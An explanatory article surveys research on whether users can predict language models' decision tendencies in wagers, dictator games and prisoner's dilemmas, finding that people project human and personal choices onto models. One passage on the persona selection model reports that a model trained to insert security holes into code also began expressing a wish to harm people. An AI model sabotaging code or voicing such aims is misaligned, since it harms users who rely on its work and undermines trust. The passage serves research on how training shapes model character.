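# Does hands-on experience teach users to predict a model's actual decision tendencies?

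## What would it mean to know how a model decides?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to a request. That text can state a choice, so people also ask them whether to take a new job, how to divide some money, or how much of their savings to put at risk. Some users go further and delegate, which means letting the model make the choice or do the task for them. Whether that is wise depends partly on how good the model is, and also on whether the user has a fair idea of what it will choose.

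Suppose a user has 100 dollars and lets an assistant decide how much of it to put into a risky investment. The investment has a 35 percent chance of paying back three times the stake. Otherwise the user loses the stake but keeps the rest. The user expects the assistant to stake about 36 dollars, but it stakes 12. With 36 at risk, the user would have ended up with either 172 dollars or 64. With 12 at risk, the possible results are 124 and 88. Both stakes are defensible, because each staked dollar returns 1.05 dollars on average, so the larger stake is worth about 1.20 dollars more in expectation, but its result varies much more. Still, the user's forecast was wrong, and a user who had known better might have kept the decision or told the assistant to be bolder.

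These figures come from a real experiment, except that the currency is different. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) put this wager to people and to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The average forecast was about 36, and the model's average choice was about 12.

### Tendencies and capabilities

A decision tendency is a consistent pattern in how a model chooses when no answer is simply correct, such as how much risk it takes or how much it gives away. A user who expects a model to keep most of their money in cash is predicting a tendency. A capability belief is a user's expectation about whether a model will get a task right, such as adding up a column of numbers. Someone can know exactly which sums a model gets wrong without knowing that it avoids financial risk.

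Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, use different tests to measure a model's capability and its tendencies. Their benchmarks measure how well the model solves business problems that have a best action, such as setting prices to maximize profit when it has to discover demand by trial. Their "litmus tests" have no best action. In one, the model assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equality, and the score measures how far it favors one over the other.

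Two further scores help readers avoid overinterpreting that number. A competency score measures whether the model can handle the same or a very similar task when it has a single clear goal, because a model that can't pursue either goal isn't really weighing one against the other. A reliability score measures whether the model's choices are consistent or just noise. Both checks matter for prediction, because if a model divided money at random, a user could learn only that it was erratic.

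Users can often check their beliefs about a model's capabilities easily, because the code doesn't run or the total doesn't match the receipt. When the assistant stakes 12 dollars, there is no visible error and no correct amount to compare it with. The outcome is little help, because it only shows how the investment performed. If the investment triples, the user may wish the stake had been larger, and if it collapses, the small stake looks wise. Users can discover that they misjudged what the assistant would do only if they predicted its choice beforehand and then compared the two.

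A single comparison is weak evidence of a tendency, which is a pattern over many choices. He and colleagues told their participants that a chatbot had answered each problem thousands of times and asked them to predict the average. An ordinary user sees one answer at a time, and the chatbot may answer differently on the next attempt.

### The games

Researchers mostly measure tendencies with small tasks that economists devised for people. Each task reduces a decision to a single number or a choice between two options, so researchers can score a forecast of it. Experiments on people usually use real money, so that a careless answer costs the participant something. The payoffs below are those He and colleagues used, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent.

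The wager is the investment problem above. A second version has better odds. The chooser stakes any amount up to 200 tokens for an even chance of getting back two and a half times the stake, so each staked token returns 1.25 on average. Someone who cared only about the average return would stake everything in both versions, so the amount held back measures caution.

A choice between earlier and later payment measures patience. The chooser can have 150 tokens in 30 days or a larger number in 60 days, and names the smallest later payment worth the wait, which is higher for impatient choosers. A random draw between 150 and 400 then sets the later payment. The chooser receives it if it is at least the amount they named, and otherwise gets the 150 tokens. Exaggerating that amount can't raise the draw, and it may leave the chooser with 150 tokens when they would have preferred the later payment.

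In the dictator game one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely self-interested player gives nothing. Most people give something, and a common explanation is that falling short of an equal split bothers them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simple formula for this idea. A player who gives less than the norm gets satisfaction of

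u = x − γ(n − c)²

where x is the money the player keeps, c is the gift, n is the gift that the norm asks for, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the player's wish to follow the norm. With 100 tokens and a norm of 50, a little calculus puts the best gift at 50 − 1/(2γ), or at zero if that comes out negative. A player with γ = 0.02 gives 25 tokens, and one with γ = 0.05 gives 40. Nobody has to suppose that a chatbot feels a pang of guilt for the formula to summarise its choices. In this game, knowing how a model decides would come to knowing something like its γ.

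In variants of the game, the recipient gets either two tokens or half a token for every token given. A player who wants to maximize the total should give far more in the doubled version than in the halved one, while a player who wants equal shares will respond differently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. If both cooperate, each gets 80 tokens. If both defect, each gets 70. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 60. Defecting therefore earns a player ten tokens more whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. An assistant playing for a user could defend either move, depending on how much the user cares about the other person.

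The last game asks every player for a number between 0 and 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and then 15, and so on down towards zero. So a good guess depends on how far down the others will go. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, a 2025 paper, used *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025)

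 as the title for an experiment that put this game to models in several versions, with human opponents in one and other AI models in another. Anyone forecasting a model's guess has to consider whom it takes itself to be playing. This game also sits closest to a capability test, since a poor guess can come from poor reasoning.

All of these tasks are very different from what people type into a chatbot. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compares lottery questions with dilemmas that people had written themselves, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

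Predicting what a model will do also differs from judging what it ought to do. Someone can hold a model to a strict standard of fairness in splitting money without knowing how much it will give. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate each possible split of ten pounds would be. Half read that a person had made the split, and half that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. People rated the model's offers as less appropriate, though the most common response was the same in both groups.

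### How a forecast goes wrong

Calibration is the match between what a user expects of a system and what the system does. Research on autopilots and other automatic machinery has used the word more narrowly. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use it to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

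Those labels don't fit tendencies well. A user who expects a bolder assistant than the real one is wrong, but whether that counts as trusting it too much depends on whether the user wanted boldness. Another of their terms, resolution, fits better. It refers to how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. By analogy, a user who expects the assistant to stake the same middling amount whatever the odds has poor resolution, even if the forecasts are right on average.

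A mental model is the picture of a system that a user relies on to predict its behaviour. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, say that people build it through interaction, influenced by prior knowledge and expectations. They complain that researchers use the term loosely and study it by very different methods, from interviews and drawings to prediction tests. Their example of a harmful mistake is a programmer who believes that a coding assistant can't read the files on a project's "ignore" list, and who may therefore unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. A prediction test is the most direct way to study users' mental models of decision tendencies, because a user may describe an AI model fluently and still predict its decisions badly.

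He and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people's picture of a model can be too human. Anthropomorphic projection is expecting a model's choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are. In the wager, participants staked 32 tokens on average, and their average forecast of 36 for the model was much closer to their own stake than to the model's 12. Self-projection is expecting a model to choose as one would oneself. For example, a gambler who would stake 80 tokens expects the assistant to stake a lot, and a nervous saver who would stake 5 expects it to stake little, although it stakes 12 for both.

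One error can mislead users even when the other does not. If a developer built a model that always made the average human choice, anthropomorphic projection would do no harm, but the gambler and the saver would still predict its choices wrongly. Either error can also make delegation look safer than it is. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, both lead people to delegate decisions they would have done better to keep.

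### What counts as experience

"Experienced user" can mean several things, and what we should expect such a user to know depends on the meaning. One meaning is exposure, which is having used a system, whether or not the user ever learned if their expectations were right. Surveys usually measure exposure. For instance, He and colleagues asked how many days a week people used generative AI, which products they had tried and whether they paid for a subscription.

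Feedback is information that shows a user whether an expectation about the system was right. The owner of the 100 dollars gets feedback by writing down a forecast of 36 and then seeing the actual figure, 12. Someone who used the assistant every day for a year without making forecasts would get a lot of exposure but perhaps no feedback. Seeing the investment pay off wouldn't count either, because it doesn't show whether the stake was typical for that model.

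Training is instruction or practice designed to teach users how the system behaves. It might be a written description of the model's tendencies, examples chosen to show where its choices differ from people's, or an exercise in which users predict its decisions and then see the answers. Training can include feedback, but a lecture on how language models work may not.

Research on animals is a small reason not to treat exposure as knowledge. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* tested the expectation that people with more exposure to animals would see them in less human terms. People with more exposure were less likely to think monkeys sensitive to pain, but more likely to think they deceive others and tell good from evil. More exposure therefore went with different beliefs about monkeys, but not consistently less human ones,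 and some of those beliefs may be accurate because monkeys do resemble humans in some ways.

### Two expectations

One might expect repeated contact to correct users' beliefs, as it does with most tools. A driver learns how hard a car brakes without reading the manual. Lee and See describe trust as developing over time, with a person's general readiness to trust mattering most while the situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship progresses. They also cite fieldwork in which operators adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, and later on understanding.

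There is reason to expect the same with chatbots. He and colleagues suggest that people may project because forecasting a model is hard, especially for those with little experience, and they have only a simple default to go on. Someone who has watched an assistant pick the cautious option thirty times should need that default less. Theories of anthropomorphism are also consistent with this. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people humanise other agents partly because they want to understand and predict them, and uncertainty strengthens the tendency. If so, familiarity should weaken it.

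The rival expectation is that users interpret each new answer using what they already assume. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, summarise an influential theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which people reason about non-human things from knowledge of themselves and of humans in general. These two sources correspond closely to self-projection and anthropomorphic projection. Users always have this knowledge available, and a chatbot's fluent conversation gives them constant reason to use it. Knowing that a chatbot is not human may not stop them. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* recounts earlier work in which people responded socially to computers while acknowledging that computers are not human.

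On this view, a surprising choice need not change what a user expects. The user who expected 36 and saw 12 can decide that the assistant must have spotted something wrong with this investment, and still expect a bold choice next time. In ordinary use, the user may see little evidence against that explanation.

People do learn some differences between machines and humans. Festerling and Siraj report that children credit voice assistants with more accurate and faster answers to factual questions, and associate conversation, common sense and creativity with humans. These are beliefs about capability, and a child can check many of them by asking a question and hearing a silly answer. The findings lend some support to the idea that people learn about machines by using them, but they don't show that users learn what a model prefers.

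If using a model corrects people's beliefs about it, heavy users should predict its choices more accurately than newcomers, and their predictions should depend less on what they would do themselves. If users instead interpret each answer to fit what they already assume, heavy users should make much the same errors as everyone else. Users might also fail to improve because the model's choices follow no steady pattern that they could learn.

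## Do models have stable decision tendencies for a user to learn?

Watching an assistant's choices helps a user predict later ones only if the later choices resemble those the user has seen. Random variation is part of the difficulty. If a model cooperates in half of its games, at random, a user needs close to a hundred observations to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. More observations reduce this error, but they don't help much if the model favors risk in career decisions and caution in financial ones, or if its choice depends on something in the conversation that the user never thought relevant. The developer may also replace the model before the user has made a hundred observations.

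### Risk in surveys, lotteries and real dilemmas

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* provides the best evidence on whether a model's risk-taking carries over from one kind of choice to another. Fish and colleagues examined whether standard measures of risk-taking predict how a model answers someone who brings it a real decision. They tested 54 models that six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026, and gave 547 people some of the same tests.

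The first measure was a survey in which respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do thirty things, such as taking a skydiving class, having an affair or voicing an unpopular opinion. Their score is the average rating. For the skydiving class, xAI's Grok 4.20 chose 6 and cited a personality drawn to exploration, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra chose 3 and pointed out that it can't take classes.

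The second measure was a set of lotteries. The model chooses between, say, a 50 percent chance of 1,000 dollars and a guaranteed payment, and the researchers vary the payment to find the point at which the model switches to it. That switching point is the certainty equivalent, CE. Comparing it with the lottery's average payoff, EV, gives a score:

risk score = (CE − EV) / EV

A model that switches at 300 dollars, when the lottery pays 500 dollars on average, scores −0.4. A model that chooses only by the average payout scores about zero.

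For the third measure, 254 of the participants each wrote two risky dilemmas from their own lives, and the researchers added 26 from public chat logs. Every model wrote advice. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compared answers two at a time and picked the riskier one or declared a tie. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such comparisons into a score s for each adviser:

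P(A's advice is riskier than B's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two advisers with equal scores are equally likely to give the riskier answer, and a gap of 1 raises one adviser's chance to about 73 percent. The judge model was imprecise. It matched the participants' own labels exactly in 66 percent of pairs, compared with 39 percent expected from guessing. Two other judge models ranked the advisers almost identically, so the ranking is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but all three could share a bias.

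The researchers also measured which advice people and models preferred to receive. They offered each person or model a choice between an answer from Grok 4.20, which is a relatively bold adviser, and one from GPT-5.6 Terra, which is cautious.

Only 29 of the 54 models passed the checks that they could do the arithmetic and that their answers weren't mostly noise. A risk score wouldn't have meant much for the other 25. More capable models were more consistent on all eight tests (two versions of the survey measure, two of the lottery measure and four of the dilemma measure), although the evidence was weaker for one test. This instability may therefore fade as models improve.

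Among the 29 models, the survey score predicted how risky a model's advice was and which advice it preferred, while the lottery score predicted neither. Among people, the survey score also predicted which advice they preferred and the lottery score did not, but neither score predicted the advice they wrote for others. Survey scores accounted for 28 percent of the variation in preferred advice between models and less than 2 percent between people.

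Watching an assistant turn down gambles doesn't reliably show a user how it will respond to other kinds of risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of rafting through springtime high water at 5 out of 7. But when offered a 1 percent chance of $10 million or a certain $30,000, it took the $30,000, although the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 favoured risk in both cases. A user who predicted one answer from the other would have been right about Grok but wrong about Claude. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey answers reflect openness to experience, while its lottery choices reflect caution about money.

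Small gambles are even less informative. With ten dollars at stake, many models simply calculated which option paid more on average and chose it, so a user who tested an assistant this way would often have seen only arithmetic. Differences between models appeared only at stakes of a thousand dollars or more, and even then they didn't predict the models' advice. The best predictor of a model's advice was its advice on other dilemmas.

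The survey result can help researchers rank models, but the effect is far too small to tell a user what the assistant will say about quitting a job. When Fish and colleagues reduced each answer to a recommendation of the riskier or the safer course, one extra survey point raised the chance of the riskier recommendation by about five percentage points. The 29 models span only 1.3 points, so on this estimate the highest- and lowest-scoring models would differ in six or seven recommendations out of a hundred. Five newer models, released after the main data collection, loosely followed the same trend.

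### Influences the user may not notice

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) gave models an investment game in which the surroundings should not have affected their choices. A bond always pays 3 dollars. A stock gains or loses 10 dollars each round, and a good stock gains three times in four while a bad one gains once in four. The model plays six rounds without being told whether the stock is good or bad. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's average payoff is 10p − 5, which exceeds the bond's only when p is above 0.8. If the stock is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, a model that maximizes average payoff would buy it after at least two more gains than losses.

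Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a sports team in defeat, and asked what it brought to mind. Zheng told the models that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones.

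That gap is a problem for a user who tries to learn by asking questions, because the model would explain the odds correctly and then choose differently depending on the mood of the conversation. The experiment made the model focus on each picture, so a holiday photo earlier in a chat may have less effect. The effect was also weaker in OpenAI's GPT-5 series than in the older models Zheng tested.

Small models can react to even smaller changes in a prompt. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve freely downloadable models through repeated prisoner's dilemmas and other games. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed the two moves, without changing any word or payoff, cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40.

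Across the games, presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the model a selfish character to play, shifted it in 56 of 111. A user could in principle learn how a model responds to content, but some of those responses are hard to foresee. Telling one model to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 points, which few users would expect.

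Averages can also hide patterns that a user needs to know to predict a model's choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play companies racing to develop AI, each choosing between safe and fast work in every round. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to their rivals' moves and to being ahead or behind. The study is exploratory, but it matches an older result from *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), which tested chatbots in trust games in the winter of 2023–24. In these games, one player sends points, which are tripled, and the other decides how many to return. The chatbots' reactions to the other player looked random, and telling a chatbot to play a selfish or an unselfish person affected its choices more than which company had built it.

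### Are models nicer than people?

If models consistently differed from people in one direction, a user could start from human behaviour and adjust for the difference. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected fifteen studies comparing models with people in games and found models "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. Nash-converging means moving towards a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

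The summary that models are both more cooperative than people and closer to the Nash equilibrium is problematic as a rule for prediction. A model can't be both in a single prisoner's dilemma, where the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. The summary combines departures from human behavior in opposite directions. Its clearest result is that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. Teo also worked largely from abstracts, which rarely gave the size of the difference.

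Tests from 2026 still find a lot of cooperation, with clear exceptions. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people in repeated games with changing partners. People cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, and several of the models more than 80 percent. In Bin Tareaf's games, ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73 percent of rounds and the other two in 7 percent or fewer, all outside the human range of 20 to 50 percent.

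*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the main source on larger commercial models and covers 25 models and 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2 percent and GPT-5.4 at 48.4 percent. The bigger models tended to exceed the human rate of about 37 percent. However, the human rate comes from one-shot games, while the models played repeated games, in which cooperating can bring later gains. This difference may explain some of the models' apparent generosity.

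Offers in the ultimatum game varied in the same way. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People offer about 40 percent on average. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, and OpenAI's newest offered less. So the first guess that a model will be nicer than a person is decent for some companies' models in 2026 and bad for others.

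A user might do better to learn a model's rule for responding to opponents than its average cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. A user who expected it to copy its opponent's last move would be surprised far less often than one who knew only its average of 71.5 percent. That average also depends on which opponents the model faces. Affonso tested the frontier models only once against each scripted opponent in each game, so their exact rates are uncertain.

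Users can observe a model for a long time without seeing how it acts in the case that matters. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. A user who had seen only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect the models to differ so much in the tenth.

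### When a new version arrives

Some evidence once suggested that newer models were becoming easier to predict from human habits. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models classic questions from psychology. In the first of one pair, a person with $1,000 chooses between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, a person with $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same in both questions, but most people take the safe option in the first and the gamble in the second.

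On six questions of this sort, about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once and the later Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. On ten questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, the later model was instead the more rational one. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to two and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. If these trends had continued, users who assumed that a model decides as people do would have become better at predicting its preferences and worse at predicting its beliefs. But six questions is a small sample, and these models date from 2023 and 2024.

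In Affonso's games, newer versions cooperated less than older ones in one model family and more in another. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini, moving from above the human average to below it. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 28.5 in 2.5 and 56.8 in 3, moving from below the human average to above it. Anthropic's four frontier models all stayed between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

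Advice about risk shows a similar split between companies. The table gives some of the scores from Fish and colleagues. A higher score always means more risk.

| Model | Survey (1 to 7) | Large lotteries | Advice on people's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.67 | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.61 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −0.39 | −0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.93 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
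| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.84 | −0.44 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −0.43 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models and GPT-5.6 Sol the most cautious. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge would pick GPT-4.1's answer as the riskier of the two about four times in five. Yet their lottery scores hardly differ, and GPT-5.6 Sol's survey score is slightly higher. A user who tracked OpenAI's models only through wagers would not have noticed the advice becoming more cautious. By the same formula, the judge would pick Claude Opus 4.5's answer as riskier than Opus 5's only 54 percent of the time.

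When a new model replaces an old one, an experienced user can predict its behavior less accurately than a newcomer. Suppose one user has learned that GPT-4o Mini cooperates half the time, while another knows nothing about models and assumes they cooperate 37 percent of the time, as humans do. If GPT-5 Mini, which cooperates 6 percent of the time, replaces GPT-4o Mini, the experienced user is wrong by 44 percentage points and the newcomer by 31. The experienced user also does worse when Gemini 3 Flash replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an error of about 28 points compared with the newcomer's 20. Among Anthropic's frontier models, the experienced user does much better, because predictions based on the old model are off by at most a few points and those based on the human average by more than thirty.

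Users can notice a large shift quickly. If a model that used to cooperate half the time hadn't changed, it would have about a 3 percent chance of defecting five times in a row, so an attentive user who saw this would suspect a change. Smaller shifts take more observations to detect, and a new model may be released before a user has made enough of them. The models that Fish and colleagues tested include six numbered releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, that all came out within a year.

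### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think that users who see a chatbot as a kind of person are partly right. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people, and to do that well it has to represent their beliefs, aims and temperaments. It becomes something like an author who can write many characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *The persona selection model*, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and not something that developers must work to instil.

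The main evidence is that training a model on one behavior can change others in odd ways. Researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, and it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but sabotage suggests that its writer has a malicious character, while doing as asked suggests an obliging one. Studies of models' internals also support this view, since they show that models reuse the representations they formed for characters in their training text to represent the Assistant.

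If this is right, a user can predict what a model will do from its character, as one does with people. The survey result fits this view well, since answers about skydiving probably wouldn't predict career advice unless some common disposition lay behind both.

Even if models enact human-like characters, this gives users only limited grounds for projection. The Assistant is a particular character, and Marks and colleagues report evidence that models represent it close to helpful, professional types of people. It also draws on stories about AI. A conscientious adviser handling someone else's savings might well stake less than most people would stake of their own. It therefore makes more sense for a user to ask what such an adviser would do than what the average person, or the user, would do. Characters can also differ between companies. Knowing that GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 both enact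 human-like characters wouldn't let a user predict that one cooperates 1.5 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent.

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. They attribute such lapses to the model portraying the Assistant badly. They may be right, but this explanation favours their theory, because it counts human-like behaviour as support and treats strange behaviour as poor acting. They admit that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour supports their view. The cause hardly matters to a user trying to predict the model's choices, since a choice that changes with the order of the options is equally surprising whether or not it comes from poor acting.

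Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the character has aims. They expect that much heavier training after the first stage could make assistants less like characters, although they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when such training grew a lot. Many of their examples come from Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. Affonso found that written reasoning was most alike across sizes and versions in Anthropic's models and varied widely in OpenAI's, so thinking in terms of a character may work better for Claude than for its competitors.

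## How do people predict a model's choices, and how far off are they?

In January 2025, He and colleagues gave ten tasks to 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One task was the wager in which people expected GPT-4o to stake about 36 tokens, but it staked 12. The session took 13 minutes on average.

In the first half, participants made nine choices for real money: two wagers, a choice between an earlier and a later payment, four dictator games, a prisoner's dilemma and the two-thirds guessing game. In the second half, they forecast what an AI chatbot had chosen on average in the same nine tasks and in a 200-token dictator game they hadn't played. They could read the chatbot's instructions, which described it as "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant" working for a busy user who might earn tokens from its answer.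 A forecast within 10 percent of the chatbot's average earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. For the 100-token wager, only forecasts of 11 or 12 qualified.

Participants got no feedback during the session and learned their earnings only at the end. They couldn't use the result of one forecast to improve the next, so the experiment measured the expectations they brought with them.

The researchers didn't say which chatbot it was, but their pre-registration, a plan filed before they collected data, specified GPT-4o. That document, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), also fixed the number of participants and the formula for accuracy, so the researchers couldn't have chosen a model afterwards to make people's forecasts look bad.

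GPT-4o had to answer with only a number or letter, with no reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer and averaged over those probabilities. So anyone who imagined a chatbot working through the odds had the wrong picture of how GPT-4o answered.

### Closer to people than to the model

He and colleagues summarise each task with a score called relative prediction accuracy. If X is the average choice that people made, P their average forecast and Y the model's average choice, the score is

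r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The score is 1 when the average forecast equals the model's choice, 0 when it equals the average human choice, and 0.5 when it is equally far from both. In the 100-token dictator game, people gave 27.27 tokens on average and predicted that the model would give 31.68, but the model gave 48.94. The forecast was 17.26 tokens below the model's choice and 4.41 above the human average, so the score is 1 − 17.26/(17.26 + 4.41), or about 0.20.

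That was the best score of the nine, and the worst was 0.08, in the guessing game. The last column of the table shows a separate measure, self-projection, which is explained with the regression below.

| Task | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 (35% chance of triple) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
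| Stake from 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Smallest later payment worth the wait | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift from 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
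| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The researchers' software detected 33 participants copying text from the page, perhaps to paste it into a chatbot for help. Excluding them lowers the scores to between 0.05 and 0.17.

A low score can come with a small error. When the recipient got only half of each token, people's predictions were off by just nine tokens, because the model's gift was close to their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score was only slightly lower, but predictions were off by 41 percentage points.

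The formula also ignores direction, which matters for the first wager. People expected the model to be a little bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious than they were. The published score of 0.15 suggests that their forecast moved slightly towards the model's actual choice, when it moved away. A signed version, (P − X)/(Y − X), would give −0.22 for this wager and still give 0.20 for the 100-token gift.

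Anthropomorphic projection may also be only part of the explanation. In four of the tasks (the 200-token wager, the later payment, the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game), the average forecast was closer to the middle of the possible range than to the human average. People with no idea what a chatbot would do might scatter their guesses over the whole range, which would put the average near the middle even if nobody had thought about human behaviour. The dictator games are better evidence of projection, because the forecasts there were around 30 percent of the money, close to what people gave and well below half.

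### Why "cautious" is a poor description

In the first wager, GPT-4o staked 12 percent of its tokens, while people staked 32 percent on average. In the second, it staked 62 percent and people staked 46 percent. A user who had concluded from the first wager that GPT-4o is cautious would have wrongly predicted that it would stake less than people in the second.

When the average return per token rose from 1.05 to 1.25, the model's stake rose by 50 percentage points, a much larger change than in people's own choices. Participants didn't foresee this. Their forecasts of the model's stake rose by only 12 points, from 36 to 48 percent of the tokens.

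People's predictions were also insensitive to payoffs in the dictator games. GPT-4o gave 39 tokens when the recipient got half of each one and 64 when the recipient got double. People gave about 28 and 29 themselves, and predicted that the model would give 30 and 33. To predict GPT-4o well, a user would have needed to know how strongly its choices respond to how much each token yields. Two wagers and a few giving decisions are too little evidence to establish such a rule, but it describes those choices better than any single adjective would.

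Describing GPT-4o as "generous" fits its gifts but not its choices in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates in that game gives up 10 tokens and the other player gets 20 more, the same exchange as giving away 10 tokens in the doubled dictator game. GPT-4o gave away 64 tokens in the doubled dictator game but cooperated only 10 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The labels may explain part of this difference. Cooperation was labelled A and the other move B, and a model that must reply with a single letter may choose one letter more often regardless of what it stands for.

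Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied models in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer. Some models made very high offers that looked altruistic but reflected the risk of refusal. A user who mistook those offers for kindness could badly overestimate what the same model would give a stranger who couldn't refuse.

### Reading oneself into the model

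The averages can't show whether bold people expected a bold model. To find out, He and colleagues fitted a straight line for each task:

forecast = α + ρ × (own choice − average human choice) + error

Here α is the average forecast, and ρ (rho) measures self-projection. If ρ is 0, a person's own choice doesn't help predict their forecast. If ρ is 1, when one person gives ten tokens more than another, their forecast for the model is also ten tokens higher.

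For the 100-token gift, ρ was 0.35. On the fitted line, a participant who kept everything would expect the model to give about 22 tokens, and one who gave 50 would expect about 40. The model gave 49. The second participant's prediction was closer, but only by luck, since the first participant's would have been closer if the model had given much less.

Across the nine tasks, ρ, which measures the link between people's own choices and their forecasts, was clearly above zero, ranging from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the doubled dictator game. People's own choices accounted for only 8 to 25 percent of the variation in their forecasts. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because people's choices vary from day to day and this noise weakens the measured relationship. Someone who stakes 40 tokens today might stake 30 tomorrow. When the researchers used each person's choices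 in related tasks to correct for this noise in the wagers and dictator games, the estimates of ρ rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

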